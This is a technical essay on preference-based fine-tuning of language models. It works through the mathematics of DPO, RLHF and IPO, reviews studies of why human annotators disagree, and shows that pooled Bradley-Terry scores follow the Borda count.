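Suppose that β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, and that partway through training the policy's log-probability is 2 higher than the reference's for the chosen response and 3 lower for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one.

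Multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

The update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its size is proportional to β times a weight, which is the probability the model gives to the rejected response being preferred, here 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, the weight is 0.5 for every pair. If the margin were −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly therefore get larger weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

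When β is small, even a modest predicted preference requires a very large change in the policy. For DPO to predict a 75 per cent preference with β = 0.1, the margin has to reach 1.10, so the two log-ratios must differ by 11. The policy's odds of writing the chosen response instead of the rejected one must be about 59,000 times the reference model's.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-ratio were −1 and the rejected one's were −6, the margin would still be 0.5, and the loss and weight would be the same. So the policy could improve its loss while becoming less likely to write the response that the annotator preferred. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability strays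 from the reference. When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the dataset may not contain them. In RLHF, the policy would eventually write some of those responses and the reward model would score them.

### Where the methods agree and where they part

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy under ideal conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) summarise the original result in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It requires the Bradley-Terry model to fit the preferences perfectly and the reward model to reach the best possible fit. The argument also assumes the policy can take any set of probabilities. Real training uses limited data and networks that fit imperfectly, so this theoretical equivalence doesn't guarantee similar results.

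The original DPO experiments favoured DPO. When the task was to write positive film reviews, scored by an automatic sentiment classifier, DPO achieved higher scores than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. In another experiment, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and preferred DPO's 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. Human raters who compared the two methods' summaries with each other chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites later work in which methods with a separate reward model did better. Which method does better probably depends a good deal on the task and on how carefully each is tuned.

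Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This assumption can fail, as it did in the example above with β = 1. The reference model favoured B by 1.39 in log-odds, and A's higher score offset only 1 of that, so the optimal policy still favoured B.

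The paper defines an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the preferred response more than the reference did, but still less than they favour the rejected response. In the example, these are the policies that write A more than 20 but less than 50 per cent of the time. DPO can lower its loss by moving through this space, even though every policy in it writes B more often than A. By the paper's theorem, RLHF and DPO optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference is good enough to rule this case out for every pair in the data.

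That seems too strong, because the derivation of DPO works whichever response is more likely under the optimal policy. With a score gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73 per cent of annotators would choose A. Given unlimited comparisons in that proportion, DPO's loss is lowest when the log-odds of A against B have risen by exactly 1. The policy then writes A 40 per cent of the time, as it does at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also leaves the rejected response more likely here, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. The example therefore shows a limitation of both methods, since the KL-penalised objective does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one.

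Their practical concern is more convincing. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO may slow down long before the preferred response becomes as likely as the rejected one. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a reference model could give a short rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than that of a long preferred one. With β = 0.1, the margin would already be 5 by the time the two responses were equally likely, and the weight would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so training could easily stop before that point.

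Yang and colleagues propose a method that adds a constraint to push the preferred response above the rejected one. They define the "human-preferred" response as the one with more than a 50 per cent chance of winning a comparison. The goal is therefore the same whether 51 or 99 per cent of people prefer a response.

### When every label agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify a problem that affects DPO more than RLHF in practice. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. As described earlier, no finite score lead for A is large enough to fit this preference. With an infinite lead, the formula for the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference, therefore has no effect on this pair.

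The same thing happens when a small sample is unanimous but the population isn't. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 52 per cent of the time. Most responses appear in only one comparison, with a single label, so the observed preference rate for most pairs is 0 or 1. That label doesn't show whether 99 per cent or 51 per cent of people would make the same choice, but in either case it pushes the fitted gap in the same direction without limit.

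The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so nothing in the loss stops the policy from widening the margin further.

The reward-model loss has the same form, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF fares better because reward models underfit. Developers penalise extreme scores, which keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty can balance it when they train the policy. DPO skips the reward model and so lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation and warns that DPO's policies may become deterministic, always giving the same response to a prompt.

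This account of RLHF is plausible, but it means that RLHF benefits from failing to fit the Bradley-Terry model properly. DPO also remains usable, because developers can stop training early and because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on one pair therefore can't change that pair's probabilities alone.

### Optimising the win rate instead

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues generalise the problem to maximising the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus the KL penalty. Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed source of comparison responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

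That function rises very steeply near 1. Raising a response's win rate from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to it, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31. An objective of this kind therefore gives the second improvement more than five times the weight of the first, although it wins over only the last few dissenters. That weighting is hard to justify as a description of what people want.

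Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its win rate itself. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this as ordinary RLHF with a different reward, namely the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. The optimum has the same form as before:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the response's average win rate against the comparison responses. Voting theorists would recognise w as a Borda score. It always lies between 0 and 1, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this bound as the reason why IPO avoids DPO's over-optimisation. DPO's implicit reward has no bound, so it can overwhelm the KL term.

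Like DPO, IPO can learn directly from pairs. At the optimum, the log-odds of any two responses differ from the reference log-odds by (w(y) − w(y′))/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write this as a squared error and show that they can replace the unknown win rates with individual labels, which changes the expected loss only by a constant. The loss for a labelled pair is

( log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

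Suppose two responses, A and B, appear equally often as the opponent, and A always beats B. If we count a response as winning half the time against itself, A's average win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β gives the target 1/(2β).

With β = 0.1, the target is 5. The two log-ratios in the worked update, 2 and −3, differ by 5, so IPO's loss for that pair would be zero and the pair would cause no further change. DPO would continue to push the responses apart.

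The next table shows how far each method would eventually shift the policy if the dataset contained many labels for one pair, A and B. Each number is the increase in the log-odds of A over B relative to the reference, with β = 0.1.

| Labels that favour A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, so it also allows circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). A version that generates new responses during training is equivalent to a method from Nash learning. The evidence that IPO works better is weaker than the theoretical case for it. According to the 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the original demonstration that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting used a synthetic bandit problem, a toy task with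 no language in it.

Because the target is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this. A larger KL penalty makes the target smaller, so this will happen more often.

IPO also makes the choice of comparison responses more important. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and how developers sample the comparison responses. In the earlier example, A beats B 75 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent and A beats C 60 per cent. If the three responses appear equally often as opponents, A has an average win rate of 0.62 and B has 0.50. If C makes up 80 per cent of the opponents and A and B 10 per cent each, A's average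 is 0.61 and B's is 0.68. IPO would then boost B more than A, although three quarters of the judges prefer A to B. This reversal couldn't happen if the Bradley-Terry model were true, because the response with the higher score would then do better against every opponent.

### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues defend the use of the Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling, then argue that a reward model doesn't strictly need it.

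Sun and colleagues defend using the Bradley-Terry model for reward modelling despite the shortage of data. They contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per language model. Preference datasets are far too sparse to estimate a separate score for each response, but a reward model can use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows. The proof also requires that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that few of the compared pairs are extremely one-sided.

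Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to put them in the right order. Any transformation of the true scores that preserves their order gives the same winner, even if it gives the wrong preference probabilities. They call this property order consistency. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to pursue it.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It takes a single response, without the other one in the pair, and predicts whether the annotator chose or rejected it. The log-odds of "chosen" serve as the score. One advantage is that developers can use almost any standard classification software.

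Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They simulated the annotators with an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the "true" ones. The simulated annotators picked the response with the higher true score with probability σ(ηΔ), where Δ is the score gap and η is the choice sharpness. Changing η produced annotator error rates from 5 to 38 per cent, and the training sets ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. To test a trained reward model, the researchers generated 500 responses to a prompt with a language model, used the reward model to pick one, and checked that response's true score.

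The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry reward models, although the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers also lost less performance as label errors increased, and they kept their lead at every training-set size. They had this overall advantage even though the simulated annotators chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A correct formula for choices evidently doesn't guarantee the most useful scores from limited, noisy data.

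The experiments also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. These improved the reward models, especially when two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. A scoring model can easily compare a poem with a recipe because it gives each a number, but human annotators may find it confusing to say which is better.

The argument from order consistency covers picking the best response from a batch, which is how Sun and colleagues tested their models. It applies less easily to the KL-penalised objective, which depends on the size of the score gaps. Suppose the reference model produces three responses equally often, their true scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The optimal policy then produces the middle response 24 per cent of the time. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.1 and 2 preserves their order but reduces the middle response's share to 12 per cent. If some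 group of users likes the middle response best, they see their favourite half as often, even though the reward model ranks all three responses correctly.

The error rate in human data is also hard to know. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair had a right answer and each labeller independently missed it at the same rate, that rate would be about 16 per cent, high enough to favour the classifier. But this calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, as did the simulations, where all the simulated annotators shared one set of true scores and differed only by chance. When two labellers want different things from a response, there may be no single true order for either kind of reward model to recover.

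## Whether disagreement between annotators is noise

A 70 to 30 split in favour of response A over response B could mean that every annotator wavers and picks A 70 per cent of the time, or that 70 per cent of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. The disagreement is noise only in the first case.

Halpern and colleagues grant that treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. To test whether it is noise, researchers must ask the same people to judge again.

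### Asking the same person twice

If everyone judged the pair again after forgetting their first answer, a person in the wavering population would give the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while everyone in the decided population would repeat their answer. Two different people agree 58 per cent of the time in both populations, so telling the populations apart requires comparing how often people agree with themselves with how often they agree with others.

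More generally, let q be one person's probability of picking A and m the average of q over the population. Two different people give matching answers with probability 1 − 2m + 2m². Two answers from the same person match with average probability 1 − 2m + 2m² + 2Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance of q across people. The difference, 2Var(q), is zero when everyone has the same q and, for a given m, largest when every q is 0 or 1.

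Real populations are presumably mixed. If half of the people always pick A, a tenth always pick B and the rest choose at random, A again gets 70 per cent, and people asked twice give the same answer 80 per cent of the time.

The test is imperfect because people who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, and people whose circumstances have changed look less so. A stable answer also doesn't show why someone gave it, since a person who misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them the same way next week.

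### Five sources of disagreement

Some annotators make careless mistakes because they skim, get tired or click the wrong button, and a developer would want to average these mistakes out. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Unclear instructions are harder to spot because annotators can each apply their own reading consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Averaging their choices mixes answers to three different questions, so the developer should rewrite the instructions instead.

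Annotators also disagree about facts. One may notice that a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine while another misses the error. A majority vote will be correct only if most of the annotators know the right dose, so a developer would do better to check it.

When annotators differ in taste, such as whether they like short answers or a warm tone, nobody is mistaken. Averaging their preferences produces something close to the majority's taste, which slightly annoys everyone else every time they use the model. A developer who can offer only one model may accept this.

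Averaging is least appropriate when annotators disagree because their moral or political values differ. People disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot should take a side on abortion or help with a request that is legal but distasteful. A developer may still need a single policy, but someone ought to choose it openly and defend it. Treating the minority's answers as errors sets the policy without anyone having to argue for it.

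Researchers who label text for other purposes ran into this problem earlier. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right.

### What annotators disagree about

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from mistakes and how much from differences in taste or values.

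Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that collect several judgments per pair of responses. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared the responses in each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000, three to five annotators rated both responses for helpfulness from one to five, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences in ratings. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them felt strongly.

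By this definition, annotators disputed 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's public release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual judgments from its creators.

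The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
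| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are matters of taste. Moral and political disputes appear mainly in cases involving refusals, and almost only in MultiPref. This difference between datasets probably reflects their prompts more than their annotators.

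Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Four people with identical preferences who each made a mistake 12 per cent of the time would split on 40 per cent of pairs, so the 39 per cent rate of disagreement in MultiPref does not rule out noise. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again to check whether their choices were consistent. If one response is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason for a split, but an annotator with no settled view about length could have picked either.

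Strong, opposed preferences are harder to explain as careless mistakes. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator rated response A significantly better and another rated response B significantly better.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators should disagree most often when two responses have nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset and checking them on 500 new pairs.

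The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen pair the annotators disagreed on has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their reward gaps were about as large on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones. Training on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice did not help.

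This counts against the idea that disagreement is only noise around a shared score, though not conclusively. The reward models matched an annotator's preference only 65 to 68 per cent of the time, so the gaps between their scores were imprecise. The definition of a disputed pair also excludes pairs where every annotator had only a weak preference, and noise should cause the most disagreement on those pairs.

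The researchers also trained a model that gives each response a spread as well as an average score. It detected disputed pairs somewhat better than the ordinary models, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices just as well. The text of the responses evidently contains some information about which pairs will divide people, and models that give only a single score do not use it.

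AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner in 73.8 per cent of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. The researchers then used a model of the spread in people's ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test of chatbots. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time.

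### Asking a wider range of people

Most preference datasets draw on a narrow pool of annotators, who may disagree less than the public does. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the census in Britain and the United States. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models, two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

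Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities mattered to them. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

The models' ranking changed with the topic and with the participants' location. Zephyr-7B did very well in controversial conversations but poorly in unrestricted ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral 7B rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and a Llama model fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Some of this movement must be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings.

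No model was the favourite of most participants. In the American sample, the most popular model's answer to an opening message had a 45 per cent chance of being the one a participant liked best. But a population with one shared ranking and a lot of noise could also produce that figure.

Better evidence of real differences comes from participants who asked about the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings still differed within such clusters, so the differences don't all come from the choice of topic. However, these clusters are small, and because participants usually wrote their own prompts, PRISM has few cases of several people judging identical responses.

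Meta's Community Alignment project began with a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and showed each person 20 of them. Every prompt came with a default response from a Llama model and three edited versions, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

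The researchers averaged each person's choices along both dimensions. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. In English, all 21 language models they tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Some of that spread between people must be noise. If a person's average on one dimension comes from about seven prompts, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, someone who chose at random would average more than 0.15 from the midpoint about a third of the time. The figures for people in the corners therefore probably overstate how many hold firm views. A fairer test would be whether the people who chose traditional answers on half of the prompts also chose them on the other half.

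The survey also showed that ordinary preference data can miss disagreement because annotators see too narrow a range of responses. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained even one that leaned traditional. Annotators who see four similar answers have to choose on small details, so their real differences go unrecorded. When the researchers asked the model for four responses that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60 per cent.

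Zhang, Milli and colleagues used that method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how people disagree with each other but not whether each person chooses consistently. The number of judgments per person may be more useful for assessing consistency. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can look for patterns in a person's choices, such as always choosing the shorter response, without asking the same question twice.

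### Consistency within one person

In a few studies from 2026, annotators answered the same questions more than once. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared a response that used personal information from their earlier chats with one that didn't. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called it much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

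A person who favours one response in each pair with probability 0.8 would repeat their own choices 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which matches the study's overall rate. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree only 68 per cent of the time, less often than InstructGPT's labellers did. This is a serious point in favour of treating disagreement as noise. But ten people are a small sample, and the pairs differed in an unusual way. Each person also judged responses to their own questions, so the study can't compare self-agreement with agreement between people.

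*DRACULA* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its participants, all computer science researchers, chose which actions a literature-search agent should take, such as defining a term or comparing benchmarks. After five months, 18 of them chose again for some of their old queries. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.67, where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95.

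A language model given some of a participant's own choices predicted the rest of that participant's choices with a score of 0.68. It scored 0.60 when given the same number of examples drawn from all participants. If the participants had differed only by chance, using their own choices should not have improved the predictions.

Some participants had good reasons for changing their minds. One wanted basic definitions in a report for other people but rejected them when reading it alone. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) likewise found that people often revised their ratings of a response after acting on it. A developer who treated these changes as carelessness would discard the better-informed judgment. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate such passing circumstances from a person's lasting traits.

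The clearest direct comparison of disagreement within and between annotators comes from ratings of similarity rather than preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When annotators saw a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Ratings by two different people were that close only 78 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. So people used the scale differently, even on a question with little moral content.

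### When there is no preference to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have moved too quickly from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as a difference in values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and answer differently months later. If annotators do the same, they may have no preference to aggregate or to personalise a model to.

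Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that this answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind, so the person was forming a new judgment each time.

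They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, 17 per cent of the annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These examples show that measurement error can be large, but they come from rating scales, which the earlier discussion of comparisons gave reasons to distrust. Someone whose rating of a response drops from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the same alternative both times. The PRISM figures also imply that four fifths of the near-duplicate ratings were within 15 points of each other.

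Inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than consistent ones did. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the noise shifts ratings in one direction and won't average out. Another explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, a filter for unreliable annotators would also remove many of the more permissive ones, and a developer could mistake a change in whose values count for an improvement in data quality.

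On many prompts none of this matters much, because people agree. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.97. By contrast, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among trained annotators who judged personalised responses. Disagreement depends heavily on what the developer asks about, so a single noise rate for a whole dataset is unlikely to be right for most of its prompts.

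### Group and individual

If people's preferences really differ, demographic groups are an obvious way to describe the differences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) represents a person's preference between language models as a baseline plus separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. Under this formula, two people who match on all three have the same expected preference.

The evidence suggests that grouping annotators by shared traits, such as country or profession, misses much of the variation in their preferences. The survey behind Community Alignment found wide variation within each country. *DRACULA*'s participants shared a profession, yet each participant's own history predicted their choices better than their colleagues' histories did. In PRISM, identity had some influence on what people chose to discuss. Women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often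 than men, and older people talked more about elections. But 84 per cent of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed a related labelling task, judging sexism in tweets, with a statistical model that accounted for annotators' demographics. Individual annotators still differed in ways their demographics did not explain, with a variance of 5.5, but the variance between tweets was about six times as large, at 33.7. The ratio may be different for preferences between chatbot responses, because there is often no equivalent of an obviously sexist tweet.

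Group differences can still matter when one model has to serve everybody. Kirk and colleagues simulated the choice of such a model by having 100 people from PRISM's American sample pick the one they rated highest on average, then measuring how well it suited others. Models picked by men alone tended to suit the whole sample less well than models picked by a representative group. When only white participants picked, the whole sample did at least as well as with a representative group, but the non-white participants did worse, which the overall average did not show.

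## What a single score records when people disagree

Suppose people really do differ, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. Reward-model training and DPO pool everyone's choices and fit a single set of scores to them.

### Why pooled choices do not fit the model

When annotators disagree, their pooled choices generally don't follow any Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half of the annotators give responses A, B and C strengths of 9, 3 and 1. They choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 75 per cent and A over C 90 per cent. The other half have no preference and choose at random. Across all annotators, A beats B and B beats C 62.5 per cent of the time each, and A beats C 70 per cent of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, odds of 5 to 3 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 25 to 9 for A over C, which is 73.5 per cent rather than 70, so no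 three scores can reproduce the pooled results.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single Bradley-Terry model generally cannot represent a mixture of several. The exceptions include any case with only two responses, where some score gap always fits. A larger population can also happen to fit, as the earlier group of judges with six different rankings did.

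The fitted gap differs from the average gap because the logistic function flattens out at both ends. Suppose half of the population values A above B by 4 and the other half is indifferent. The average gap is 2, and if everyone had that gap, A would win 88 per cent of the time. Instead, the two halves choose A 98 and 50 per cent of the time, which averages to 74 per cent, so the model fits a gap of only 1.05. People who already choose A 98 per cent of the time can hardly choose it more often, so most of the strength of their preference does not show up in the data.

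### The scores follow the Borda count

Even when the model is wrong, the fitted scores rank the responses by their Borda scores, the average win rates on which IPO is based.

Suppose that one prompt has n responses, every pair appears equally often, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and each response can have any score. Let P(y beats z) be the share of people's choices between y and z that go to y. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y beats z) over the other n − 1 responses z.

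The proof starts from a fact about maximum likelihood derived earlier, that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z),

where both sums run over every response z except y. The right-hand side is n − 1 times the Borda score of y.

Now add a half to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the extra half on the left is the model's prediction for y against itself, so the sum on the left can include y:

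Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = (n − 1) × Borda(y) + 1/2,

with the sum now running over all n responses.

Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses z. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t because σ does. So y has a higher score than y′ exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The argument still works if developers penalise large scores, because the penalty adds a term to f that also increases with t. This matters when some response wins every comparison, since no finite scores would fit without the penalty.

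According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind this result appears in Zermelo's work, and Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson and co-workers stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) later restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and showed what it means when annotators differ. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate a voter ranks lower.

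The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's score, so by the theorem these factors also follow the Borda order. Shirali and colleagues prove the same for DPO with unlimited data.

Real training has limited data, and a reward model uses the same network for every response, so actual scores follow the Borda order only roughly. But the theorem shows that this order is the target of training, and more data or a larger network will bring the scores closer to it without changing the target.

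### A worked example

In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, response A is blunt and B is warm. We now add a third response, C, that gushes with sympathy. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank them A, B, C because they like bluntness, tolerate some warmth and can't stand gushing. The other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its score is 0.7. C's score is 0.2. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, with scores of about 0.31 for A, 0.62 for B and −0.93 for C.

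| Comparison | People who choose the first response | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions reproduce each response's total wins but get the comparison between A and B wrong. The model predicts that a majority will prefer the warm response, when a clear majority prefers the blunt one.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same preferences in an example where five people rank colours. Three rank them blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five like blue best. They consider this result counterintuitive and use it to argue for replacing RLHF.

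B does have an advantage, though, because nobody ranks it last, while A is the last choice of 40 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses, so it tends to select a compromise over a response with a narrower majority behind it. The usual complaint is that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of different lengths. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium. With their numbers, medium has the lowest average value of the three but the highest Borda score, by 0.503 to 0.498.

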